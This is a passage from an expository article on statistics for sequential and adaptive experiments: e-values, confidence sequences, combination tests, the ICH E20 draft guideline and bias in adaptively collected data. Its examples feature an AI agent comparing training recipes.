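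Stopping on a lucky result exaggerates the estimated effect, even with stricter thresholds. The FDA therefore asks for estimates and intervals that take the stopping rule into account. The bias can be small in any one case. In the stroke trial, the estimated odds ratio in favour of clot removal was 2.24 at the decision to stop and 2.28 after the investigators included all 221 patients enrolled by then.

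### Betting against the null hypothesis

Planned interim looks at the data require a maximum sample size and a schedule that doesn't depend on the results. An agent that can always launch another batch may have neither. It needs a test whose error rate holds no matter when the agent stops collecting data, and such tests are based on e-values.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values count against the null hypothesis. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever data collection stops. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains both as the money of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

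In the recipe example, both models attempt the same randomly drawn items, one at a time. Items that both pass or both fail don't help tell the recipes apart, so the agent skips them. On each remaining item, exactly one model passes. If the two models are equally good, which is the null hypothesis, each has a 50% chance of being the one that passes. The agent starts with an imaginary $1 and always stakes half its money on the new recipe. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the game is fair and the agent's money is an e-process.

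The agent rejects the null hypothesis if its money reaches $20, which is 1 divided by the error rate of 0.05. Suppose the new recipe loses the second item and wins all the others. After ten items the agent has 1.5^9 × 0.5 = $19.22, which is short of the threshold. The win on the eleventh item brings the agent's money to $28.83, so it can stop and report that the new recipe is better.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For an e-process E and an error rate α, if the null hypothesis is true,

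P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Imagine a gambler who starts a fair game with $1, can't borrow, and always leaves on reaching $20. If the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, the average amount on leaving would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1. No strategy for leaving a fair game can raise that average above $1. The inequality covers all stopping rules, including rules nobody wrote down, so the agent may check after every item, stop because the computing budget has run out, or continue because $15 looks promising.

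This freedom makes each observation weaker evidence. An ordinary one-sided test of ten wins in eleven gives a p-value of 0.006, but that p-value is valid only if the agent fixed the number eleven in advance. The p-value that remains valid under any stopping rule is 1 divided by the most money the agent has had so far, here 1/28.8, or 0.035. The bet also tests only whether the new recipe is better. To allow for the possibility that it is worse, the agent can run a second game that bets on the old recipe and average the two amounts, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. After ten wins in eleven, the average is $14.4, so the agent needs one more win.

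Unlike a planned trial that fails at its last look, a game that stops at $12 because the agent ran out of budget can be continued. The agent can report the $12, and next month it or another agent can resume from there with fresh items. Evidence from separate experiments combines in the same way, by multiplication, even if the first result prompted the second experiment. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that this works only if every experiment tests the same null hypothesis, which in medicine is rarely quite true. If an agent changes the item pool or the grading script between experiments, it may be testing a different claim.

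### Why each bet must come before the result

The agent can vary its stake from item to item, using what it learned from earlier items. The game is fair only if the agent sets each stake before it sees which model won. An agent that chose afterwards could stake half its money on every item that the new recipe won and nothing on the others. It would never lose money, and after eight wins it would have $25.60. If the two models are equally good, the new recipe wins about eight of every sixteen items on which they differ, so the agent would soon reject any null hypothesis.

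Agents can make this mistake in less obvious ways. If the agent discards an item as badly worded after the new recipe has lost on it, it has in effect withdrawn a losing bet. Changing the order of the items can matter too. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalysed a 1965 trial of four kinds of ulcer surgery, simulating the order of the patients because no record of it was available. Treatment A had seven deaths among 100 patients, and treatments B and C had one each. Yet the money peaked at $15.3 in the comparison with B, below the $40 threshold, and at $45.8 in the comparison with C, where all seven deaths under A happened to come before the one under C. An agent that could reshuffle its items and play again would often find an order that crosses the threshold. The order and the betting rule therefore have to be on record before the models attempt the items.

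A badly chosen stake doesn't cause false positives, but it can make a real improvement undetectable. Staking half is ideal if the new recipe wins 75% of the items on which the models differ, and the money then reaches $20 after about 23 such items. But if the new recipe alone passes 15% of all items and the old one alone passes 10%, the new recipe is five points better and wins only 60% of the items on which they differ. An agent that stakes half will then lose money in the long run, even though the new recipe is better. With a stake of one fifth, which is ideal at 60%, the agent would need about 150 such items to reach $20, or 600 items in all.

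Sokolova and Sokolov measured how the stake affected power in a simulated trial with up to 200 patients per group. The best stake, 31% of the money, gave 72% power, and a stake of 50% gave 59%. A stake of 10% gave 12%, because the money grew too slowly to reach the threshold in time. The false-positive rate stayed below its limit throughout.

### Confidence sequences

An agent usually has to report how large an effect is as well as whether there is one. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for the effect's size at each moment of the experiment, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with that probability only at a sample size fixed in advance, so an agent that keeps recomputing the interval as data arrive and stops when it excludes zero loses the guarantee.

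To build a confidence sequence, the agent plays many games at once, one for each possible size of the effect. In one game it bets against a gain of zero, in another against a gain of one point, and so on. At any moment, the interval consists of the values whose games have not reached $20. By Ville's inequality, the game against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval is unlikely ever to exclude the true value.

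The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In a simulated trial with 2,000 patients per group, modelled on a trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19, Sokolova and Sokolov's interval for the difference in mortality was 9.4 percentage points wide. An ordinary 95% interval for the same number of patients would be about 5.3 points wide.

An agent using a confidence sequence can also stop when its estimate is precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes a rule that ends data collection once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it excludes zero. Under this rule, the agent stops with a precise estimate even when a recipe is useless, whereas a rule that waits for significance would keep it collecting data indefinitely. Conjoint experiments are surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as two job applicants, whose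 features the researcher has randomised. The paper found that, in these experiments, sequential stopping often ended data collection early more than half the time and often reduced the sample by over 25% on average, relative to a fixed design. Its intervals rely on an approximation that improves as data accumulate, so an agent shouldn't trust them when it has only a few observations, whereas the bet on single items is exact from the start.

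An agent can also use e-values to decide when to abandon a weak idea, by betting against the claim that the gain is large enough to be useful. In one simulation by Sokolova and Sokolov, a treatment raised the response rate by 3 percentage points, when a worthwhile gain was at least 10. With up to 300 patients per group and a 10% error rate, this method found the treatment not worthwhile in 53.5% of trials, and in half of those it did so within 108 pairs of patients.

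### Comparing the two approaches

Sokolova and Sokolov also compared five stopping rules in 50,000 simulated trials with no effect and 50,000 with a real effect, which raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. Each trial had up to 200 patients per group and twenty looks at the data, and the target was a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%.

| Stopping rule | False positives | Power | Average patients per group if the effect is real |
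|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| O'Brien–Fleming-style thresholds | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian probability above 0.975 | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
| Bayesian probability, threshold raised to about 0.998 | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

Among the rules that kept to the target, planned thresholds had the most power, 14 points more than the e-value. The gap depends on the size of the effect. With five looks and the same 30% starting rate, planned thresholds had 98% power and the e-value had 90% for an effect of 20 points, but for an effect of 10 points they had 55% and 26%. Changes to a training recipe often bring gains of less than 10 points.

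The e-value rule loses power partly because it leaves some of the permitted error rate unused. In the table, its false positive rate was 1.2%, when 2.5% was allowed. When Patra and Jha simulated 100 looks with a 5% limit, their e-value procedure had a rate of 2.2%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent, and its result explains the difference in power. In betting terms, a conventional 5% test ends with exactly $20 if it rejects the null hypothesis and with nothing if it doesn't. This uses all of the permitted error rate, but a near miss leaves the gambler with nothing. The e-value gambler usually ends somewhere in between, which leaves part of the error rate unused but keeps money for another round.

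Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses under continuous checking, with 75% power for the e-value and 10% for the O'Brien–Fleming-style rule. That comparison is doubtful because their recalibration of the rule evidently failed, leaving 4.3% false positives against a target of 2.5%. In theory, going from five checks to continuous checking up to a fixed maximum raises the last O'Brien–Fleming threshold only from 2.04 to about 2.24. Frequent checking alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer e-values.

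The better reason to use an e-process is that the agent has to fix less in advance. With planned looks, it must commit to a maximum sample size, a set of thresholds or a spending function, and a schedule that doesn't depend on the results. If the result falls short at the last look, the agent can't add data. With an e-process, the agent must fix the null hypothesis and set each stake before the corresponding result, but it needs no maximum or schedule. An agent that may stop at any time therefore needs an e-process or another test with the same guarantee. If outside software controls the looks and the budget is fixed, using planned thresholds will detect more of the real improvements.

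### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think the stopping rule should not affect the evidence. Suppose the new recipe wins ten items and then loses the eleventh. The same data give a one-sided p-value of 0.006 if the experimenter had planned to use eleven items, but 0.001 if the experimenter had planned to continue until the first loss.

Bayesians compare two hypotheses with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, so it affects both probabilities equally and cancels out. Dennis Lindley made a similar argument in 1957. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported the argument with simulations and advised researchers to decide from the results so far whether to collect more data, a practice called optional stopping.

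Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with one. He drew the size of each effect from the prior, the distribution that describes how plausible the analyst considers each size beforehand. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or it had 25 observations. The odds were accurate despite the optional stopping. For instance, among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, about 3.5 times as many came from the favoured hypothesis as from the other. Hendriksen and colleagues prove in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) that this holds for any stopping rule.

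de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept the result but question what it means in practice. It holds on average over effects drawn from the prior, and most researchers use a default prior that comes with their software and doesn't describe what they believe. One popular default, a Cauchy distribution, gives very large effects a substantial probability. Applied to a fertiliser for maize that normally grows to two metres, it could imply a chance of more than one in twenty that the average plant will reach eight.

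The two statisticians repeated the simulation with one realistic effect, a fertiliser that makes wheat grow to 130 centimetres instead of 100. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size but far off with optional stopping, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence. Some default priors also change as data come in. One common prior for regression depends on which fertiliser doses the researcher has applied so far, so adding three pots to the original twenty changes the prior. It is then unclear which prior should govern the decision to stop.

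A Bayesian who truly believes the prior can still ignore the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald grant this, though they quote Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the subjective school, who both warned that such beliefs are always somewhat vague. An AI agent that merely accepts a statistics package's default prior does not hold such a belief, so it cannot ignore the stopping rule on these grounds. People who read its reports will also want to know its error rate, meaning how often it announces effects that don't exist.

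Some Bayes factors can be used to answer that question. If the null hypothesis completely specifies the probabilities of the data, every Bayes factor against it is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. The bet in the recipe example is such a Bayes factor. If the new recipe really wins 75% of the items on which the models differ, a win is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable as under the null hypothesis, and a loss is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as probable. The $28.8 is therefore also a Bayes factor of 28.8.

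Most null hypotheses leave some quantity unspecified, such as how much the measurements vary, and the error guarantee then holds only under conditions on the prior. De Heide and Grünwald show that it holds if each unspecified quantity also appears in the alternative hypothesis, has a certain mathematical symmetry, and is given the one prior that matches this symmetry. They conjecture that it holds in no other cases. The standard Bayesian version of the t-test, which compares averages, meets these conditions.

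Stopping rules based on the probability that a treatment is better need separate calibration. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, stopping once that probability passed 0.975 gave 13.5% false positives, and meeting the target required a threshold of about 0.998. A Bayesian could object that the simulation assumes an effect of exactly zero, which the rule's prior gives no probability. But that assumption is close to the normal situation for an agent that tries many changes to a training recipe and finds that most have almost no effect.

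The conditions on the prior also fail for the most obvious version of the recipe comparison, in which each model attempts its own random sample of items. The null hypothesis is then that the two pass rates are equal, with their common value unspecified, and no prior of the required kind exists for it. An agent that uses a default Bayes factor in this case and stops whenever it chooses has no proven limit on its false-positive rate. The bet on shared items avoids this problem because two equally good models each win half of the items on which they differ, whatever their pass rate.

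## Changing the design while the experiment is running

An agent may use early results to change an experiment as well as to decide when to stop it. After a promising but inconclusive first batch, it may use more test items than it planned. It may also drop a weak recipe, or concentrate on the kind of item where the gain looks largest. Statisticians have had methods for such changes since around 1990. With these methods, the agent analyses the data from before and after the change separately, then combines the two results by a rule it fixed at the start.

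### Why the agent can't simply pool the data

Suppose the agent compares the two training recipes on 500 items per model, and the new recipe leads by about 4.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.08. (All p-values in this section are one-sided, and the permitted false-positive rate is 5%.) The agent then decides how many more items to test, tests them, and runs an ordinary test on all the items together.

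If the recipe does nothing, the chance that this final test comes out significant depends on how many items the agent adds. After a lucky start, the chance is 18% with 500 more items per model and peaks at 20% with about 185 more, because a short extension hardly dilutes that start. After a bad start, a longer extension makes a false positive more likely. If the new recipe trails by 1.5 points, the chance is 0.2% with 500 more items and 2.9% with 4,500 more.

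When the total is fixed in advance, chances like these average out to 5% over all possible first batches. An agent that stops if the first batch is already significant, and otherwise always picks the most favourable extension, can raise the average to 11.5%. FDA's draft guideline similarly warns that a conventional analysis can more than double the false-positive rate in trials that set their sample size from the interim effect. An agent can do this unintentionally, because adding a few items after a near miss and many after a poor start looks like sensible budgeting.

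### Combining two p-values

Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a solution in 1994. The agent calculates a separate p-value from each stage's data, then combines the two. Brannath and Fischer illustrate this with Fisher's product test, which multiplies the p-values.

1. Before the experiment, the agent fixes the design and test for the first stage, the rule for combining the stages, and the limit that the product must not exceed.
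2. After the first stage, it calculates the p-value and locks it.
3. It designs the second stage, using everything it has learned, and records the design before collecting any new data.
4. It calculates a second p-value from the new data only. If the product of the two is at most 0.0087, it rejects the null hypothesis.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Exact p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so the probability that the product of two independent ones is c or less is

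c × (1 − ln c),

which equals 0.05 when c is 0.0087. If the second p-value in the example is 0.03, the product is 0.08 × 0.03 = 0.0024, and the agent can report an improvement. A first p-value of 0.0087 or less would have settled the matter alone, since multiplying by the second can't raise it. Allowing for that early exit, the overall p-value is 0.02.

The redesign doesn't invalidate the conclusion as long as the agent chooses the number of new items before testing them. A useless recipe then has a 3% chance of producing a second p-value of 0.03 or less, whether the agent tests 500 items or 5,000. More generally, whatever the first stage showed, a useless recipe's chance of producing a second p-value of u or less must be at most u, for every u between 0 and 1.

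Overlapping stages can break this condition. In some trials, patients who enrol before the interim analysis have their heart attack or relapse after it. The FDA warns that if investigators use other information about these patients to redesign the trial, the false-positive rate can rise even with an adaptive test. An AI agent creates the same problem if it reads the early loss curves of unfinished training runs, redesigns the experiment in response, and then counts the finished runs as new data. To prevent this, the agent can assign each run to the stage in which it began and fix the length of the runs beforehand.

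### The error rate that remains for the second stage

The product test determines how strict the second stage is. After a first p-value of 0.08, the second can be as high as 0.0087/0.08, or about 0.11, for a significant result, so the second stage is an ordinary test with an 11% false-positive rate. In 1995, Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger introduced the conditional error function, which gives this rate for every possible first-stage result. The experimenter can choose any function with values between 0 and 1 whose average is at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true.

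Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer showed in 2001 how to change an experiment whose design made no provision for changes. The agent calculates the probability, given the data so far, that the original plan would reject a true null hypothesis. Any new plan with that false-positive rate can then replace the rest of the old one. The agent can decide when to switch after seeing results, and can switch for a reason it didn't foresee.

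The table compares the product test with a plan to test two equal batches and pool them.

| First-stage p-value | Rate left by the product test | Rate left by the planned pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% (reject now) | 60% |
| 0.02 | 44% | 39% |
| 0.08 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.50 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 1.0% | 0.02% |

Each method's figures average 5% over all first-stage p-values, so the agent has to commit to one method before the first stage. If it waited and took the higher figure in each row, the average would exceed 5%.

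The agent can also use the remaining rate to decide how large to make the second stage. Suppose the true gain is four points and the agent uses the product test. Another 500 items per model would detect the gain 53% of the time, and about 1,850 would detect it 90% of the time. A new experiment that ignored the first batch would need about 2,500. If the second stage has 1,850 items and gives a p-value of 0.03, the lead in that stage is about three points. An ordinary test on all 2,350 items would then give a p-value of 0.01, half the valid p-value of 0.02.

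Some of the methods have a drawback that comes with their flexibility: they weight the data unevenly. A common alternative to the product test adds the z-scores of the two stages with weights fixed in advance. If the agent planned two batches of 500 items with equal weight but then extended the second to 1,850, each item in the second batch counts about half as much as each item in the first. The agent can't correct the weights afterwards, because they would then depend on the first result.

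Sample-size changes are easier to handle when they don't depend on the observed difference between the models. The number of items the agent needs depends partly on the overall pass rate, which it can estimate from both models' answers without knowing which model gave which. The FDA recommends this blinded re-estimation when the uncertainty is about such background quantities. An ordinary test can still be suitable afterwards, for example when comparing the averages of two groups in a reasonably large trial. It may not be suitable when the aim is to show that one treatment is no worse than another by more than a set margin.

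### Dropping a recipe partway through

Now suppose the agent starts with two new recipes, A and B, and compares each with the old one. After the first stage, A has a p-value of 0.04 and B has 0.30, so the agent drops B and uses the rest of its budget on A. If it carried 0.04 forward as though A had been the only candidate, it would overstate the evidence for A, because the lower of two p-values is more likely to be this small by chance than a single p-value is.

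Brannath and Fischer describe the usual remedy, closed testing. To claim that A works, the agent must reject two null hypotheses: that A does nothing, and that neither A nor B does anything. It can get a first-stage p-value for the second hypothesis by multiplying the smaller of the recipes' p-values by the number of recipes, which gives 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The new data on A can be used to test both hypotheses, because both imply that A does nothing. With a second-stage p-value of 0.03, the products are 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 and 0.08 × 0.03 = 0.0024. Both are below 0.0087, so the agent can claim that A works.

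If the agent had started with ten recipes, the same first result for A would count as a p-value of 0.40 against the hypothesis that none of them works. The second-stage p-value would then have to be 0.022 or less, so 0.03 would not be enough. The correction counts every recipe the agent tried, including those it dropped after one batch. However, the agent doesn't need a fixed rule for choosing which recipe to continue. It could choose the second-best recipe because the best one made the model slow, and the bound on the error rate would still hold.

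### Redesigning after every batch

In June 2026, Brannath and Fischer proved a formal equivalence with e-values that holds for every conditional error function. In betting terms, the gambler's money equals the remaining error rate divided by the original one.

After a first p-value of 0.08, the product test leaves a 10.9% chance of a false positive, which is 2.18 times the original 5%. A gambler who started with $1 therefore has $2.18, and stakes all of it on the second p-value being 0.109 or less. A useless recipe produces such a value 10.9% of the time, so a fair bet pays about 9.2 times the stake, and a win gives the gambler exactly $20.

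The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose an agent has been betting item by item and has reached $12 when its budget is almost gone. Its remaining error rate is 12 × 5% = 60%, so it can finish with one ordinary test on fresh items and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is 0.60 or less. This lenient threshold still keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, because a useless recipe would have reached $12 at most one time in twelve, and 60% of one twelfth is 5%.

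An agent can redesign its experiment after every batch, without setting a maximum number of batches or planning beyond the next one. Before each batch, it must fix that batch's design and how each possible result will change the remaining error rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the new rate must on average be no higher than the current one.

In 2002, Brannath, Martin Posch and Bauer published the recursive combination test, a version of this procedure for p-values. Suppose the agent has an error rate of 10.9% left after its first batch and decides to run at least two more. It sets up a new product test for them at that rate, with a limit of 0.0228. If the second batch gives a p-value of 0.20, the rate left for the third is 0.0228/0.20, or 11.4%. If the agent had declared the second batch to be the last, the experiment would have ended without a finding, because 0.20 exceeds 10.9%. The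 agent has to decide whether a batch is the last one before it sees the result, because otherwise it could test the batch as the last one and continue if that failed.

The equivalence also shows how to recover some of the power that e-values lose. In the earlier example, the agent stopped with $28.83 when $20 was enough. Brannath and Fischer prove that a test that can overshoot like this before its last stage always has a false-positive rate below the permitted one. They show how to turn it into a combination test that rejects in all the same cases and some others. The conversion requires knowing the e-values' distribution under the null hypothesis, which isn't possible in some complicated problems. The agent also can no longer choose its significance level after seeing the data, which e-values allow in a certain sense, but this doesn't matter if it always uses 5%.

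### What the draft guideline E20 asks for

Drug regulators accept changes during a trial, but they ask for more than a valid false-positive rate. On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write common rules, endorsed a draft of its E20 guideline for public comment. The guideline applies to confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials meant to establish that a treatment works, and four of its requirements are statistical.

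Under FDA's draft, the company running a trial has to justify an adaptive design by comparing it with other designs, including non-adaptive ones. The draft also recommends keeping adaptations few and simple. An agent that redesigned its experiment after every batch could keep its error rate at 5% and still not satisfy the draft. The draft allows more adaptation in exploratory trials, because a separate trial usually follows to confirm the finding. An agent can do the same by searching freely and then running one simple, fixed comparison on new data.

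The company also has to specify the design in advance, including the number and timing of the interim analyses, what may change, the expected rule for changing it, and the final analysis. The draft doesn't cover unplanned changes, although Müller and Schäfer's method would control the error rate for many of them. Under the draft, methods that remain valid if the investigators depart from the expected rule are generally preferable. Investigators might depart from a plan to continue with the more effective of two doses, for example, if both turn out to work equally well and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem.

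Most adaptive designs need a special method, such as a combination test, to control false positives. If no formula gives the error rate, the company can estimate it by simulating the trial with an ineffective treatment. The draft suggests 100,000 or more repetitions for each scenario. Simulations can't cover every situation in which the treatment has no effect, so the draft calls for extra justification of designs that depend on them.

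Finally, the trial has to produce estimates with little or no bias and accurate confidence intervals. Combination tests don't ensure this, because continuing with the better of two recipes inflates the estimated gain even when the test correctly finds that the recipe works. A larger sample can also make a trivial gain statistically significant, so the draft asks companies to judge beforehand how large an effect would matter.

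*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency received 22 sets of comments on the guideline. Industry groups welcomed a common standard but objected to the repeated demands for justification. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European drug industry federation EFPIA argues that non-adaptive trials should need justifying too, because a trial without interim looks may continue long after the data could have shown that it would fail. A group of industry statisticians complained that companies would have to produce simulations even for standard, well-understood designs. These complaints are mostly about the extra work, and an agent can write a justification and run simulations with little effort, though someone still has to check them.

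EFPIA also objects to the draft's "anticipated" rules, which investigators may override. It argues that these rules leave unclear whether the design is fixed, and that methods flexible enough to allow overrides may lose the efficiency that adapting was meant to provide. The objection also applies to agents. A combination test protects the false-positive rate whatever the agent decides, but nobody can calculate an experiment's power or expected cost if the agent may ignore its own rule.

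EFPIA wants the draft to ask for estimates with limited bias and to drop the option of no bias. One standard unbiased estimate for two-stage trials makes no correction when a trial stops early with a positive result, even though a lucky start is most likely in that case. It makes a large correction when the trial ends at the second stage with a very clear positive result. An estimate with a small bias is often closer to the true value on average.

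FDA published E20 in September 2025 as a draft "not for implementation", and it is unconfirmed whether the guideline has since become final. The ICH Assembly, which adopts guidelines, scheduled a meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* describes ICH's 19 November announcement that it had adopted a guideline on how long medicines keep, but does not mention E20.

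### When the question changes

All these methods assume that both stages test the same null hypothesis. If the agent changes the hypothesis between stages, it can still multiply the p-values, but the result means something different.

Suppose the first stage uses items of all kinds and gives a p-value of 0.01. The gain looks largest on mathematics, so the agent tests only mathematics items in the second stage and gets a p-value of 0.80. The product of the two p-values is 0.008, below the limit of 0.0087. The agent has validly rejected the combined null hypothesis that the recipe helps neither on the whole pool nor on mathematics. But it can't claim a gain on mathematics, because the new mathematics items provided no evidence of one.

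To support that claim, the agent must also reject the hypothesis that the recipe does nothing for mathematics, using mathematics items from both stages. If the first-stage items gave a p-value of 0.05, the product is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the claim fails. This procedure works if the agent named mathematics as a possible focus before it started. The FDA likewise requires trials that may narrow to a subgroup of patients to name that subgroup in advance, and asks for earlier trial results or biological reasons to expect a larger benefit in that subgroup. If the agent instead found mathematics by scanning twenty categories, all twenty count as candidates, just as the dropped recipes did.

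A change of treatment or measurement raises the same difficulty. If the agent edits the recipe or the grading script between batches, a significant combined result shows only that at least one version had an effect, as measured at the time. An agent that makes such edits after every batch could keep its false-positive rate at 5% for months without establishing which version works. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025) summarises a 2007 paper in which European regulators addressed this problem. According to the regulators, rejecting a combined null hypothesis after some design changes may not be enough to establish a convincing treatment effect. They also want reassurance that the effect still refers to the same patients, treated under similar conditions.

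When the question itself has changed, the agent can treat the first stage as exploration and test the new claim at the full 5% level using only fresh data. It loses the evidence from the first stage, but it now tests the null hypothesis that its claim depends on rejecting. The agent must choose between this test and the combination test before the second stage begins. If it sees the results first and then reports whichever test is significant, it has two chances of a false positive.

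## Estimating effects from data the agent chose to collect

A valid test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If the agent uses earlier results to decide which recipe, test item or subgroup to measure next, the plain average of its results can be biased, even if every measurement is genuine and the agent reports all of them. Statisticians can often correct the bias if the agent made its choices partly at random and someone recorded the probability of each choice.

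### Why the plain average comes out too low

Suppose an option succeeds half the time. The agent tries it once, and tries it again only after a success. Half the time the first trial fails and the observed average is 0. A quarter of the time a success and then a failure give 0.5, and a quarter of the time two successes give 1. The expected average is

0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375,

although the true rate is 0.5. After a lucky start, the second trial pulls the average back towards the truth. After an unlucky start, no second trial follows to correct it.

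*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, every option's average is too low in expectation unless the number of trials it gets doesn't depend on its own results. First, raising an option's average so far never makes the agent less likely to pick it. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. For example, an agent tries two options once each and gives a third trial to the one that did better, or to the first if they tie. If both have a true success rate of 50%, the expected average of each is 43.75%.

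Collecting more data doesn't always remove the bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a greedy rule that always picked the option with the highest average so far could drop the best option after a few unlucky results and never try it again, so that option's average stayed too low. A rule that gave extra trials to little-tested options soon removed the bias for the best option, but not for the others.

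An agent that looks for a model's weaknesses produces the opposite bias. It returns to the categories where the model has failed, so it underestimates each category's failure rate and makes the model look better than it is.

### Why the apparent winner looks too good

An option's measured average can be too low across all runs of an experiment, but too high in the runs where that option wins. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows both effects in a two-stage design. The agent divides the first half of its trials equally between two options, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever is ahead.

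Suppose both options are training recipes that pass 60% of test items, and the agent has 2,000 items. On average, the recipe that leads at halfway finishes with a measured pass rate of about 60.4%, and the other finishes with about 59.0%. A reader sees a gap of about 1.5 points between two equally good recipes. If we pick one recipe before seeing any results, its measured pass rate will be about 0.3 points too low on average, because it is as likely to trail as to lead and the error is larger when it trails.

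The "winner's curse" inflates the leader's score, just as it inflates the score of the best of twenty useless recipes. Nie and colleagues attribute this bias to selective reporting, so correcting for how the agent sampled doesn't remove it. The agent can get an unbiased estimate by testing the leader again on fresh items.

### Weighting by the sampling probability

The sampling probability is the chance, fixed before the outcome is seen, that the agent chooses a given unit or condition for measurement. In the two-trial example it is 1 for a second trial after a success and 0 after a failure. Suppose the agent changes its rule and runs a second trial after a failure with probability 0.2. When that trial takes place, it stands for itself and for four similar trials that didn't, so it should count five times. Inverse-probability weighting divides each outcome by its sampling probability:

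estimate = (1/T) × sum of (outcome / sampling probability),

where T is the number of possible trials, here two, whether or not the agent ran them all.

| First trial | Second trial | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Not run | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Success | Failure | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
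| Success | Success | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The weighted estimate is right on average. Weighting would still give 0.375 under the original rule, because that rule never allowed a second trial after a failure, so there would be no such trials to count more heavily. In that case, the agent could estimate from the first trial alone, which it always runs, or use a confidence sequence, which stays valid however many trials an option gets.

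Weighting can make an estimate much less precise. In one row of the table, the weighted estimate of the success rate is 250%. The weighted estimate's typical error is 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the plain average, and the whole difference comes from that row because the two estimates are equal in all the others. A common refinement starts from a guess at each outcome and applies the weight only to the difference between the outcome and the guess. With a guess of 0.5 for the second trial, the typical error falls to 0.50. The guess has to come from earlier data, but a poor guess only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

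The usual formula for confidence intervals can also fail for a weighted estimate, because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In the two-stage recipe example, the second thousand items add a typical error of 0.9 points to a recipe's weighted estimate if the recipe is ahead, and 3.8 points if it is behind, when each of its items counts ten times. Over many repetitions, the errors form a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, which has more extreme values than a bell curve.

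### Stabilising the variance

The amount of noise in the weighted estimate depends on which option happened to lead. Variance-stabilising weights remove this dependence. In the simplest version that Hadad and colleagues discuss, the analyst multiplies each weighted outcome by the square root of its sampling probability, then divides the total by the sum of those square roots. An outcome with a sampling probability of 0.1 counts about three times as much as one with a probability of 1, rather than ten times as much under full weighting. Each trial contributes about the same variance regardless of how the experiment went, and in a long experiment the errors follow a bell curve again.

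This introduces a small bias, because the sum of the square roots depends on the results, but the bias disappears as data accumulate. In simulations with three options, Hadad and colleagues found that the stabilised intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals around the plain average missed it far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal. But when one option was clearly best, the plain average was often the more accurate single estimate.

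The method requires that the probability of choosing each option be known and not shrink too quickly. Hadad and colleagues prove that it works if the probability of choosing an option at trial t stays above some constant times t^(−α), where α is less than 1. Their simulations used a minimum of t^(−0.7)/3, which is about 1.3% at the 100th trial and 0.05% at the 10,000th. An agent can therefore use most of its trials on promising recipes, as long as it occasionally tests the others. It must also fix the total number of trials in advance, because these intervals don't account for stopping based on the results.

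Researchers have checked such estimates less often than hypothesis tests. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies of designs that shift treatment probabilities in response to outcomes. Counting only the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 measured power and 23 of 32 measured the false-positive rate. Only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimate, and 5 of 12 measured how often the intervals contained the true value.

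### When conditions drift

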